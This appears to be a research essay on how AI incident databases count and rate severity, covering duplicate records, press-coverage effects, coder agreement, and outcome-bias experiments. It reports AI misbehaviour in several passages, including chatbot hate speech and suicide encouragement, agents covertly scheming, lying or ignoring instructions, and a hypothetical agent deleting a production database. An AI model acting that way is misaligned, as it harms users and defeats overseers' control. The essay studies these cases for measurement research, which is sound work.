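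The OECD's software labelled many articles about the same chatbot outputs, so its labels offer an accidental test of how much the source text matters. Five headlines in the Grok entry concern one claim by the chatbot, that Donald Trump, in most versions together with Musk, was to blame for deaths in the Texas floods. The software labelled four of these articles "complementary information", its category for background and follow-up, and the fifth an AI incident. The headlines do little to explain the difference. The article labelled an incident, from The Inquisitr, had nearly the same headline as The Daily Beast's "Grok Is Blaming Musk and Trump for Texas Flooding Deaths". The software's explanation for the incident label cites a further detail in The Inquisitr's article, that Grok sometimes fabricates evidence.

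Stories about Grok's remarks on Democrats and Hollywood's "Jewish executives" received all three main labels. Most were labelled incidents, one a hazard, and a blogger's commentary complementary information. An article about Grok naming the wrong film for a video clip, with the word "hilarious" in its headline, was labelled an incident of harm to communities.

So the label for an output can depend on which article the software reads. This doesn't show that emotional language caused the difference, because the articles also reported different facts, and the software might label the same article differently on a second reading. The labels are also classes rather than degrees of severity, and the entry's own "Severity" field contains only "AI incident". Mylius provides more direct evidence, having removed press commentary before rating because it had contributed to misclassifications.

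### One event, several records

A database that counts news stories can also record the same event more than once. Mengesha and colleagues warn that the OECD monitor's four-day window may lead it to treat later articles about an event as a new event. The AI Incident Database records Grok's antisemitic output as one incident, but the output appears in at least three OECD entries. The first dates from 6 July 2025, followed by *Grok 4 AI Criticized for Biased and Harmful Outputs* (2025) on 17 July and *Grok AI Spreads Misinformation and Antisemitic Content* (2025) on 1 August. The last also covers xAI's plans for "Baby Grok", a version for children.

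Other entries combine largely unrelated events. The OECD's *Generative AI systems deliver misleading answers, risking trust and safety* (2024) covers both AI-generated advice to put glue on pizza and a Purdue University study that found errors in 52 percent of ChatGPT's answers to coding questions.

Both problems affected the record of a Florida man's suicide. The OECD's *Google Sued After Gemini AI Chatbot Allegedly Encourages Suicide and Violent Acts* (2026) covers his family's lawsuit, which alleges that Gemini encouraged him. Eight days later, the OECD's *AI Chatbots Implicated in Violent Attacks and Suicide in North America* (2026) combined what appears to be the same death with a school shooting in Canada.

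In April, the death apparently appeared a third time, in the OECD's *Google Gemini Implicated in User Suicide and Mass Misinformation, Prompts Safeguards* (2026), which combined it with a study of errors in Google's search summaries. The study already had an entry from two days earlier, the OECD's *Google AI Overviews Spread Millions of Misinformation Answers Daily* (2026). The two machine-written summaries of the study give different error rates, millions a day in one and millions an hour in the other.

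Mengesha and colleagues measured how much this matters for one question. They counted OECD entries about American users in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, and then estimated how many such conversations had actually taken place:

| | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching OECD entries | 8 | 77 | 9.6-fold |
| Individual cases left after removing duplicates and composite stories | 1 | 3 | 3-fold |
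| Estimated conversations in which users sought support on suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | 3-fold |
| Estimated conversations in which the chatbot responded harmfully | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7-fold |

They argue that a raw count mixes three things: how much people use AI systems, how often that use does harm, and how often somebody reports the harm. As a formula,

records = use × harm per use × records per harm

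By their estimates, use tripled while the share of relevant conversations that were harmful fell from 60 to 33 percent. Since the entries grew 9.6-fold, the number of records per harmful conversation must have risen nearly sixfold. Someone who judged by the number of entries alone would conclude that chatbots had become far more dangerous to people in crisis, when conversations had probably become safer.

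The estimates are rough. Mengesha and colleagues had to extend OpenAI's published figures for ChatGPT to all chatbots, and they calculate only a 59 percent probability that use rose while harm per use fell. But even if the estimates were far off, the raw count would still be a poor guide.

In the AI Incident Database, the number of matching records rose from 2 to 12, while the estimated number of harms in them rose from 2 to between 10,014 and 110,025. Nearly all of the increase in estimated harms came from two records, one based on an OpenAI statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thinking and the other on a survey of harmful chatbot characters.

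The OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns*, an entry from 29 August 2026, reports that an observatory funded by the UK's AI Security Institute recorded over 300 cases in July in which AI systems escaped user control, lied or ignored instructions, nearly double June's number. The software classified this story about a count of incidents as an AI incident itself, with "direct and significant" harms that included injury to persons through cyberattacks.

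Some of the July cases may well have done harm, but the entry doesn't separate the cases that hurt someone from those in which an agent merely ignored an instruction. It may also repeat cases that the monitor had already recorded. Because the entry is a statistic about 300 events and not a report of a new one, a coder would have no definite incident to rate for severity.

### An attempt to subtract attention

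The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, tried to distinguish a rise in incidents from a rise in talk about them. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched X for posts about scheming, defined as the covert pursuit of goals that an AI system's developers or users did not intend. They avoided the news because they expected it to favour novel and emotive stories with a human victim.

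Researchers collected 3.39 million posts from October 2025 to March 2026 that mentioned AI, contained a screenshot or a link to a chat, and used words related to scheming or to reactions such as shock and fear. A language model discarded clearly irrelevant posts, leaving 183,420, and a stronger model scored these from 0 to 9 for the strength and credibility of the evidence. The researchers then merged duplicates among the 895 posts that scored at least 5, which prevents a famous case from counting many times. This left 698 separate incidents, including 14 viral ones that they reviewed individually.

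They then compared the first month with the last:

| Measure | First month | Last month | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate incidents | 65 | 319 | 4.9-fold |
| Posts that passed the first screening | 31,159 | 53,449 | 1.7-fold |
| Posts that mention AI with a negative reaction | 151,683 | 192,479 | 1.3-fold |

If incidents had grown only as fast as discussion of scheming, the last month would have had about 111 of them. The remaining 2.9-fold growth is evidence that the increase was not just people posting more about the subject. A raw count from the news doesn't include this check.

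The comparison assumes, however, that attention increases the number of posts without changing what people put in them. As scheming becomes better known, users may learn to recognise it and to attach a clear screenshot when they report it. If the chance that a user who witnessed scheming would post good evidence rose from 1 in 100 to 1 in 20, the count of incidents would grow about fivefold with no change in how AI systems behave. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that more reporting of high-quality evidence could explain part of the rise.

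Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, the lowest score that counted, so a modest improvement in the average screenshot could have lifted many posts from 4 to 5 and so increased the count. The researchers also merged duplicate incidents but not the posts they compared them with, so a month in which everyone discussed the same few stories would have a low ratio of incidents to posts, whatever the agents were doing.

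The yardstick does not measure how much people used agents. Several companies released more capable agents during those five months, and the open-source agent framework OpenClaw appeared in November. If five times as many people gave agents access to their files, incidents could rise fivefold without any change in how the agents behaved. Shaffer Shane and colleagues say that measuring the tendency to scheme would require the total number of interactions in which a model could have schemed, which only AI companies could supply. Their result is best read as evidence that incidents increased by more than a rise in talk about scheming can explain, though the causes remain unclear.

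The August story shows how easily such figures can be reported without context. The observatory it describes appears to have grown out of this study, which had already found 319 incidents in the month to 12 March. If the two counts used the same method, July's total of "over 300" may have been close to the March figure, and the near doubling would partly reflect a lower count in June.

### When reach is part of the harm

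Media attention can distort severity ratings, but it can also increase the harm itself, because some outputs do harm by being read. A hateful post that reaches a million people can frighten and insult more of its targets than one that a single user sees. A false accusation ruins a reputation only if others hear of it, and leaked private information does more damage as more people read it. A coder who ignored reach would underrate the realized harm of such events.

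The argument depends on how the output reached people. People on X saw Grok's posts as the chatbot had published them, some in replies aimed at particular users. Newspaper readers usually also read that the posts were vile and that X was removing them. Reported hate speech may still hurt, since a Jewish reader can find the words painful even in an article that condemns them. News coverage of false advice is mostly harmless, because hardly anyone will put glue on a pizza after reading a story that mocks the idea.

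The amount of press coverage a chatbot's mistake gets can be a poor guide to how many people were actually exposed to it. Suppose two chatbots each tell users to mix two cleaning products that give off poisonous gas when combined. Suppose also that 1 in 10,000 people who receive the answer as advice follow it, and that 1 in 100 million people who read about the mistake in the news misunderstand the story and do the same.

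| | People given the advice | Readers of news coverage | Expected number who follow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First chatbot | 1 | 5,000,000 | 0.05 |
| Second chatbot | 400,000 | 0 | 40 |

The second chatbot does 800 times as much expected harm, but no journalist has heard of it. The errors in Google's search summaries, which according to the OECD appeared in 9 to 15 percent of results, are closer to this second case than the few answers that became famous are.

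Media coverage can reduce or increase people's exposure to a faulty output. It can prompt a company to fix the fault, as when Google rolled back the search feature and X deleted Grok's posts. But a fault can also outlast the coverage. *The 'Google bombing' 2000s trend is back* (Roytburg, 2024) described glue on pizza as a persistent recommendation from AI Overviews in mid-June, weeks after the first stories. A search system that draws its answers from the web might even pick up an error from articles reporting it.

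A database can respect both sides of this argument if coders record reach in its own fields and do not let it into the severity score by impression. The fields could be:

- how many people received the output directly from the system, or saw it where the system published it;
- how many saw others repeat it as true or with approval;
- how many news reports covered it as a mistake or a scandal;
- how many other users received a similar output.

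Coders would then rate the severity of the harm to a typical person exposed, and analysts could combine that rating with the first two numbers to estimate total harm. If a scale's definitions already account for the number of victims, multiplying by reach would count the same people twice. For hate speech and private information, the count would also need to include people who read coverage that reproduces the words. The last field belongs with potential harm, because a fault that gives many users the same answer is likely to do so again.

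Reach also grows over time, so coders should record it at a fixed interval, such as 30 days after the event, and note the date. If nobody knows how many people saw an output, "unknown" is a better entry than a guess based on the number of headlines. For Gemini's message to the student, coders would then record one direct recipient and an unknown number of similar outputs, and rate severity by what such a message could do to a reader already thinking of suicide.

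## How can bias in existing severity ratings be measured, and do AI coders share it?

Experiments in other fields suggest that a harmless ending lowers ratings of potential harm, and heavy press coverage may raise them. To test existing ratings for these errors, researchers would have to change the ending or the coverage in a case description and see whether the rating changes. The published checks on severity coding instead compare coders with one another, which measures reliability but would not reveal a bias the coders share.

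### How closely coders agree

The most direct check is a pilot study that the MIT AI Risk Initiative published in June 2026 to test its tracker. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently read the raw reports on ten incidents. They applied the same criteria as the tracker's language model and were told to ignore anything else they knew about the events. They scored each incident on ten types of harm, which gave 100 pairs of ratings. The reviewers' agreement on harm severity had a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.31.

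This statistic compares how far apart two coders are with how far apart they would be by chance. For each event, an analyst squares the gap between the two ratings, so a gap of two points counts four times as much as a gap of one. The average of these squares is the observed disagreement. The analyst then pairs every rating by one coder with every rating by the other and averages the squared gaps again, which gives the disagreement to expect from random pairing. The formula is

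κ = 1 − observed disagreement / chance disagreement

Suppose one coder rates four events 1, 2, 3 and 4, and another rates them 1, 3, 3 and 5. The squared gaps are 0, 1, 0 and 1, which average 0.5. Pairing the ratings at random would give an average of 3.44, so weighted kappa is 1 − 0.5/3.44, or 0.85. Unweighted kappa, which counts only exact matches, would be 0.38. For both, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

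A value of 0.31 therefore means that the reviewers' average squared gap was 69 percent as large as random pairing would have made it. This is conventionally called "fair" agreement, but the reviewers may still have agreed on most ratings, because kappa can be low when nearly all ratings fall in one category. For example, if two coders each give a 3 to 5 of 100 items and a 1 to the rest, and only two of the items they rate 3 are the same, they match on 94 items but have a kappa of 0.37. Many scores on the tracker's scale are 1s, since most incidents involve only a few of the ten types of harm.

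The figure is also imprecise. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a clinician and a pair of language models graded the importance of 20 medical facts. Their weighted kappa was 0.63, with a 95 percent interval from 0.32 to 0.86. The MIT pilot has more ratings, but they come from only ten incidents, and a confusing report could affect all ten scores for its incident.

The two MIT reviewers rated independently, then discussed their differences and settled on consensus labels. The initiative compared eight models with that consensus: Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 from Anthropic, GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, Gemma 3 27B and Kimi K2.5. On harm severity, several models, including Opus 4.6, agreed with the consensus at least as well as the reviewers had agreed with each other. Haiku 4.5, Gemma 3 27B and Kimi K2.5 exceeded that level by the widest margins.

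This comparison favors the models because a consensus usually contains less random error than one person's ratings. Weighted kappa behaves much like a correlation, and if two equally error-prone reviewers correlate at 0.31, we would expect a third reviewer of the same quality to correlate at about 0.38 with their average. A consensus reached by discussion differs from an average, but a model could still exceed 0.31 without being more reliable than a single reviewer.

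The models also differed in how often they repeated their own answers. Across the pilot's five classification tasks, Opus 4.6 gave the same answer to the same incident 94 percent of the time on average, compared with 69 percent for Haiku 4.5. Haiku 4.5 was the least consistent model overall, although it was among the best at matching the severity consensus. On another task, assigning incidents to the risk levels of the EU's AI Act, four of the eight models agreed with the consensus less than chance would predict. The initiative rewrote the instructions until Opus 4.6 reached the human level on this task too, but it tested the new wording on the same ten incidents.

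In an earlier check, from April 2025, Mylius compared some of the model's ratings in the tracker's first version with those of a human reader and estimated that roughly 20 percent of incidents had a severity score that was off by one or two points. A few were off by much more, in some cases because the original reports were sparse or inconsistent. Errors were more common for qualitative harms, such as toxic content, than for countable harms. Mylius did not give the direction of the errors. If a fifth of scores were one or two points too high and the rest were right, the average would be 0.2 to 0.4 points too high, but it would be correct if the errors went both ways equally.

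Coders agree better on some other judgments about AI incidents. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) coded 1,331 incidents involving children. They measured how well two annotators agreed on the type of harm in 150 of them, using Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa. If a report did not confirm that harm had occurred, the annotators could flag a plausible worst case, which is close to a yes-or-no rating of potential harm.

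| Judgment | Agreement between people | Agreement between a model and people |
|---|---|---|
| MIT pilot: severity of harm | 0.31 (weighted kappa) | 0.31 or higher for several models |
| Shaffer Shane and colleagues: evidence of scheming, 0 to 9 | 0.70 (weighted kappa) | 0.77 for the best of nine models |
| Mengesha and colleagues: does an incident fit a question about self-driving injuries? | 0.56 (kappa) | 0.69 |
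| Mengesha and colleagues: does an incident fit a question about chatbots? | 0.68 (kappa) | 0.81 |
| Jiao and colleagues: type of harm | 0.73 (alpha) | People only |
| Jiao and colleagues: plausible worst case | 0.58 (kappa) | People only |

The rows use different statistics and different events, so small differences between them mean little. Still, Jiao and colleagues' annotators agreed less about what might have happened than about the type of harm. Jiao and colleagues treat the worst-case flags as only indicative. The best model in Shaffer Shane and colleagues' study was Opus 4.6, and Mengesha and colleagues used the older Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model did not rate severity in either study.

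### Why coders can agree and still be biased

Imagine two coders who rate the potential harm of six agent mishaps. Three mishaps did harm, and somebody stopped the other three. Both coders take two points off every stopped event, although the facts give no reason to:

| Event | Ending | Potential harm on the facts | Coder A | Coder B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmful | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | Harmful | 4 | 4 | 4 |
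| 3 | Harmful | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | Stopped | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | Stopped | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | Stopped | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The two coders have a weighted kappa of 1, but a third coder who rated all six events correctly would have a kappa of only 0.40 with either of them. Researchers who judged coders by agreement would therefore conclude that the accurate coder needed more training.

If a project uses the consensus of biased people as its benchmark for language models, it will prefer the models that reproduce the bias, and it will revise the instructions of an unbiased model until the model agrees. The MIT pilot could not have detected such a bias. Both of its reviewers read the full press reports, so anything in the coverage that influenced them in the same way would have entered the consensus. Knowing the outcome was not a problem for them, because the tracker rates realized harm. But a project that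 used the same method to rate potential harm would have no protection against outcome bias.

Checking whether a model's errors are too high or too low can't reveal a bias it shares with the human reviewers, because their consensus defines what counts as an error. The MIT initiative found that 43 percent of the models' errors on the AI Act's risk levels were too high and 57 percent too low, and saw no strong bias. But if the reviewers had rated every famous incident one level too high, a model's ratings with the same bias would have counted as correct.

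Raters can also agree on which events are more severe while scoring all of them too high or too low. In *CAPSafe* (2026), a safety benchmark for robots and other physical agents, two language models scored the severity of hazards from 1 to 10. The models' rankings correlated at 0.94, and three human judges who compared 30 pairs of hazards agreed with the models' ordering in 93.3 percent of cases. Both results would be the same if both models had scored every hazard two points too high.

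Differences between models matter when a database replaces the model that rates its incidents. *Rating the Raters* (2026) compared language models with people in judging how insulting, violent or hateful online comments were. On average, the models agreed closely with the typical human rating, with weighted kappas from 0.70 to 0.92 depending on the question. But some models rated more harshly than others, and across 34 model raters, harshness correlated at 0.52 with scores on an index of general capability. The MIT initiative plans to reclassify all its incidents with a newer model. If it used the newer model only for new incidents, a rise in average severity could come from the change of model.

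The tracker stores the model's short justification for each classification, but a justification that never mentions press coverage is weak evidence that coverage had no influence. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) added irrelevant details to the answers that models compared, such as a recent date or the supposed writer's education. These details changed the models' verdicts, but the models rarely mentioned them in their explanations.

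Low agreement between coders doesn't prove bias. Two coders may disagree often because their scores vary randomly around the right one, even though their average is correct. Random error does make bias harder to detect, because finding a systematic shift in noisy scores takes more ratings.

### Outcome and hindsight bias in language models

Researchers who test language models as judges usually change one detail that should not matter and measure how much the score changes. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) defines scoring bias this way. Baron and Hershey used the same method with students, changing the outcome.

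Early tests suggested that models share human hindsight bias. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) asked models to estimate what independent evaluators would guess about an unknown quantity. Some prompts included the true value, which the evaluators did not know, and the study counted a shift towards that value as hindsight bias. In another 2024 experiment, Almeida and colleagues had models judge legal responsibility and found much larger hindsight effects than in people. Companies have since replaced those models, so these results are mainly of historical interest.

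A newer experiment found little hindsight bias in language models. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) reports a preregistered test with 90 short everyday situations, each with two possible outcomes. Models estimated the probability of an outcome without knowing what happened. In separate sessions, they were told that the outcome had happened and estimated what they would have predicted from the situation alone, with or without an explicit instruction to set the outcome aside.

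With that instruction, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash (tested at two levels of reasoning effort) gave the known outcome a slightly lower probability than they had in advance. The lower statistical bound on the drop ranged from 0.3 to 2.4 percentage points, depending on the model. People given a similar instruction in Fischhoff's second experiment, which used different materials, shifted 9.2 points the other way.

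Without the instruction, Sonnet's estimates were 3.93 points higher than with it, and those of Gemini at high effort were 0.85 points higher. Sonnet's estimates with the instruction had been below its advance estimates, so without it they were at most about two points above them. When Gemini at high effort gave five weighted estimates instead of one, its shift rose by 4.53 points. None of these average shifts reached 5 points, which Jhang had set as the smallest effect worth caring about. The models may have seen the situations in training, since they come from a public dataset, and they estimated probabilities rather than severity.

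*Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) found a larger effect of luck in software agents, which increasingly write themselves lessons from past runs. It tested whether these lessons treat bad luck as a bad decision. In 256 invented tasks, an agent could use either of two tools, and a log showed that one had failed less often. Nakayashiki scripted a run in which the agent chose a tool, then assigned a success or a temporary failure regardless of the choice. A model wrote a lesson from the run. A fresh session of the same model then read the log, the last result and the lesson, and named the tool it would use next.

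After the better tool had failed by chance, models chose the worse tool 11.6 percent of the time when given a lesson from that failure, compared with 0.4 percent when given an irrelevant note. The log was the same in both cases, so the lesson added no information about the tools. Eleven models gave 90,084 answers in all. The lesson clearly made six models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7, more likely to choose the worse tool. For the other five, three Claude models and two GPT models, the estimated effect was under 10 percentage points.

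Some of this could be reasonable inference, as in Hedden's defence of hindsight bias. A recent failure may mean that the tool is broken if nothing in the log rules that out. The effect was 18.1 points when the log had no information on whether failures were independent and 4.2 points when it included a statement that they were. Adding an instruction to judge the decision only by what the agent knew beforehand reduced the rate of bad choices from 11.6 to 7.5 percent.

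Good luck had no comparable effect, since the lesson from a lucky success with the worse tool barely changed the next choice. If this pattern held for incident coding, models would overreact to harmful outcomes more than they were reassured by lucky escapes, unlike Dillon and Tinsley's participants. But Nakayashiki measured choices between tools, and a model that picks the right tool next time may still rate a past run too leniently.

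*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) draws on a catalogue of biases in model judges that includes a related weakness, "fallacy oversight", in which a judge ignores errors in the reasoning and looks only at whether the final result is correct. A judge with this bias would miss bad conduct by an agent whose task ended well. *trajectory-judge* (2026) tests for it by inserting faults into the record of an agent's work while leaving its final reply unchanged. A test of outcome bias would instead need to keep the conduct fixed and vary the outcome.

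A model's ratings can also depend on the other cases it sees. In *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026), the facts of earlier cases and their recorded outcomes pushed a model's decision on a new case in opposite directions. Showing a model previously rated incidents as examples may therefore change how it rates new ones.

No published experiment appears to have varied the outcome of an AI incident and measured how people or language models rated its severity. The closest experiment with people, *Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021), measured blame. It compared people's judgments of human, corporate and artificial agents and found an "inverse outcome effect", in which participants blamed an artificial agent less when it caused harm than when it avoided harm by luck.

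This is the opposite of ordinary outcome bias. Stuart and Kneer suspect that people want to avoid a responsibility gap, in which no person answers for a harm. If their result holds for today's agents, a harmful outcome could make coders judge the agent's conduct more leniently and the company more harshly. Findings about surgeons may therefore not transfer to software, and researchers should test for shifts in both directions.

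### An experiment that would settle the question

Such a test could give coders case files that are identical except for the ending and the amount of press coverage. For the agent that tries to delete a production database, the versions might be:

| What varies | Version | What the file adds to the same facts |
|---|---|---|
| Ending | Stopped | An engineer noticed the command and cancelled it |
| Ending | Harmful | The command ran, and the company lost the records for good |
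| Ending | Not stated | Nothing, because the account stops when the agent sends the command |
| Coverage | Little | One trade newsletter mentioned the event |
| Coverage | Heavy | More than 200 news outlets covered the event |

Crossing the three endings with the two levels of coverage gives six conditions. Other files would describe chatbot outputs, ending with either a user following dangerous advice or a friend intervening in time.

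The shared facts should include how reliable the barriers were, such as how many hours a day somebody watches the screen. It would then be hard to defend a lower rating after a cancellation as an inference about the barriers' reliability. The shared text should also avoid phrases that make an outcome look inevitable. *BAIT* (2026), a benchmark of biased wording in news, lists examples such as "anyone could have seen this coming".

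Coders would rate realized harm, potential harm and the system's conduct separately. Only the ratings of realized harm should depend on the ending, so they would show whether coders had read it. Comparing ratings for each known ending with ratings for the version that states none would show whether harm raises ratings, a narrow escape lowers them, or both. Aiyer and colleagues' replication could not establish this. Coders who read about 200 articles but no ending may assume that the event ended badly, so the form should also ask what they think happened.

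Each coder should see only one version of a case, because people remember their earlier answers. With six cases and six groups of coders, the versions can rotate so that everyone rates each case once and sees each condition once. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, which used a similar design, 62 supervisors of trainee doctors scored the diagnostic decisions in six written cases whose versions differed only in the final sentence. The average score was 5.25 out of 10 when the patient did badly and 6.26 when the patient did well.

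The number of ratings depends on the smallest shift worth detecting. For a comparison of two conditions, the standard approximation is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (SD / shift)²

Here n is the number of ratings per condition, and SD is the standard deviation, or typical spread, of ratings within a condition. The value 1.96 corresponds to a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, and 0.84 to an 80 percent chance of detecting a real shift. With a standard deviation of one point and a shift of half a point, n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1 / 0.5)² = 2 × 7.84 × 4, or about 63. Correcting for the spread being estimated from the data raises this to 64.

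| Shift to detect, with a standard deviation of 1 | Independent ratings per condition |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 17 |
| 0.5 points | 64 |
| 0.25 points | 253 |

Six conditions would need 384 ratings. With the rotating design, 66 coders in six groups of 11 would provide slightly more than that, with every rating in a condition coming from a different person. If ratings varied more, with a standard deviation of 1.5, each condition would need about 142 ratings. Testing whether coverage changes the effect of the ending by half a point would take about 126 ratings per condition, because that comparison combines the random error of four averages instead of two.

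These numbers assume independent ratings, an assumption that is easy to violate with language models. A model can rate all six versions of a case in separate sessions without remembering the others. But a model as consistent as Opus 4.6 would give nearly the same answer every time, so 64 runs on one case would provide little more information than one run. Testing a model therefore requires many different cases, each rated in all six versions.

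The same method can audit an existing database. An analyst could write a second version of each record in a sample, changing only the detail under test, and submit both versions to the database's model and instructions. For a scale that covers potential harm, such as CSET's first taxonomy, the analyst would change the outcome. For the MIT tracker, whose scores should depend on the outcome, the analyst would change the amount of coverage, for example by attaching 2 articles to one version and 30 to the other while keeping the reported facts the same. Any average difference between the scores would be an effect of press attention on the tracker's ratings.

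## Can coders rate an event without knowing how it ended?

Blinding withholds from coders the information that could bias them. People are bad at ignoring an ending they know, although asking coders to do so would be easier than blinding them. When Fischhoff asked students to set aside a reported outcome, their judgements still moved towards it. Oberlader and Verschuere (2025), in *Bias is persistent*, cite a meta-analysis with 8,474 participants in which inadmissible evidence influenced jurors' verdicts even when they were told to disregard it. Newer language models, however, followed such an instruction well in Jhang's experiment on probability estimates.

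### Three ways to hide an ending

In redaction, someone removes the ending from the case file before the coder reads it. In sequential disclosure, the coder receives information in a fixed order and commits to a rating before seeing each new item. In split work, one person reads everything and prepares a file, and another rates the event from that file alone.

Redaction and sequential disclosure both involve splitting the work. Coders cannot redact their own files, and sequential disclosure needs somebody to hold back the later items, a role that forensic laboratories give to a case manager. The main difference is that a coder with a permanently redacted file can rate potential harm and conduct but not realized harm, while a coder under sequential disclosure can rate all three.

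### Sequential unmasking in forensic science

Learning that a suspect confessed can change what a fingerprint examiner reports when comparing the suspect's print with one from a crime scene, even though the confession adds no information about the ridges. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes an early experiment in which examiners changed 17 percent of their own previous judgments of the same prints after learning that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* cites a review by Cooper and Meterko that counted 29 studies with evidence of confirmation bias in 14 forensic disciplines.

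Dror, Thompson and Meissner (2015), in *Context Management Toolbox*, proposed a remedy called linear sequential unmasking. The examiner studies the crime-scene trace and records its features before seeing the suspect's print. The examiner may revise this analysis afterwards, but *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* explains that the procedure limits such changes and requires a record of them.

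The FBI had moved in this direction after it wrongly matched a fingerprint to an American lawyer, Brandon Mayfield. According to *Biased and Biasing*, the change was partly a response to an official finding that circular reasoning had contributed to the error. *Linear Sequential Unmasking–Expanded (LSU-E)* (Dror and Kukucka, 2021) extended the method to expert decisions in general, starting with the most relevant, most objective and least biasing information. *A Practical Tool for Information Management in Forensic Decisions* (Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues, 2022) turned LSU-E into a worksheet for laboratories.

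The 17 percent figure measures the bias, not how well the remedy works. Oberlader and Verschuere tested the remedy in a preregistered experiment with 308 people, most of whom had no experience assessing criminals. Participants read about a fictional man convicted of rape, used a short checklist to score his risk of reoffending, and then said how closely their own assessment would follow the score. One group saw only the facts the checklist required. A second group also saw irrelevant details before using the checklist, and a third saw those details after using it but before giving the final assessment.

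The irrelevant details pulled assessments away from the score. The data were about 23 times as likely if the details biased assessments as if they did not. Showing the details later did not help, since the data were about 6 times as likely if the order made no difference as if it reduced the bias.

Of the forensic evidence, this experiment is the closest to severity coding because participants rated a written case on a scale, although the irrelevant details were not outcomes. The third group gave its final assessment after reading those details, as an incident coder would after rating potential harm, learning the ending and then giving a "final" rating of potential harm. The experiment is therefore a good reason to publish the rating from before the disclosure, but it didn't test whether that rating is more accurate.

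Some forensic scientists object to hiding context from examiners because they think it makes decisions more accurate. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* describes a reply by Bill Thompson, who modelled how evidence leads to convictions. If irrelevant information makes examiners more willing to declare a match, the risk of convicting an innocent person can rise markedly. This reply works for a confession, which has no bearing on whether two prints match, but an AI incident's ending is some evidence about the barriers, as Hedden's defence of hindsight would suggest. A coding scheme therefore needs a place where coders can use the ending.

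### Blinded assessors in clinical trials

Medicine has much more evidence on blinding. In a clinical trial, an outcome assessor judges how each patient fared, such as whether a wound has healed. A blinded assessor does not know which treatment the patient received. Researchers can measure the effect of blinding most directly in trials where blinded and unblinded assessors judged the same outcomes.

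*Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (2012) reviewed randomised trials whose yes-or-no outcomes required judgment. Assessors who knew which treatment each patient had received exaggerated the treatment's odds ratio by 36 percent on average. An odds ratio compares the odds of a bad result with and without the treatment, so a value below 1 favours the treatment. The exaggeration came from misclassifying a median of only 3 percent of patients per trial.

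An invented trial with 400 patients shows how so few errors can matter so much:

| | Blinded assessor | Unblinded assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Treated patients who did badly | 30 of 200 | 24 of 200 |
| Untreated patients who did badly | 40 of 200 | 46 of 200 |
| Odds ratio | 0.71 | 0.46 |

The two assessors disagree about 12 patients, or 3 percent, and their kappa is about 0.90. But the odds ratio from the second assessor's ratings is about 35 percent lower, because all 12 disagreements favour the treatment. A database's comparison of severity between stopped and completed agent mishaps could be biased in the same way, even if its coders agreed on nearly every event.

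Other reviews found smaller effects or none. They report a ratio of odds ratios, the unblinded result divided by the blinded one, so a value below 1 means that unblinded assessment made the treatment look better. Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of blinding on trial results*, combined earlier studies of many kinds of trial. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* combined earlier studies of several design flaws, and *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* covered only harm from medicines.

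| Source | What it compared | Ratio of odds ratios (95 percent interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Pitre and colleagues | Blinded and unblinded assessment within the same trials | 0.86 (0.81 to 0.92) |
| Pitre and colleagues | Different trials | 0.82 (0.71 to 0.96) |
| Pitre and colleagues | Different trials, adjusted for other differences in design | 1.04 (0.88 to 1.22) |
| *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* | Different trials, objective and subjective outcomes together | 1.01 (0.90 to 1.13) |
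| *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* | Different trials, subjective harms from medicines | 1.01 (0.92 to 1.11) |

Comparisons within the same trials are the most trustworthy, because trials without blinding often differ from blinded trials in other ways. But the adjusted figure of 1.04 comes from a single study, and Pitre and colleagues rate its certainty as very low. The result for medicines is harder to dismiss because it covers 508 trials and concerns harm, which incident coders also rate.

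Experts still disagree about how much a lack of blinding biases ratings. Moustgaard et al. (2020) concluded from 142 meta-analyses that worries about missing blinding may have been exaggerated. *The PACE Trial's GET Manual for Therapists Exposes the Fixed Incremental Nature* objects to using this finding to dismiss those worries, because the same study cites the 36 percent exaggeration for subjective outcomes. On balance, unblinded assessors probably do shift ratings that require judgment, by a modest amount that varies with the setting. Rating the severity of toxic content requires more judgment than counting deaths, so it should be more exposed to this bias.

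These trials are only loosely comparable to incident coding. Blinded trial assessors know how the patient fared but not which treatment the patient received, while a coder blind to the ending knows what the agent did but not what resulted. Unblinded assessors may also hope the treatment works, and coders seldom have such a stake. The trials are better evidence for hiding the developer's name or the number of articles from a coder who rates realized harm than for hiding the outcome.

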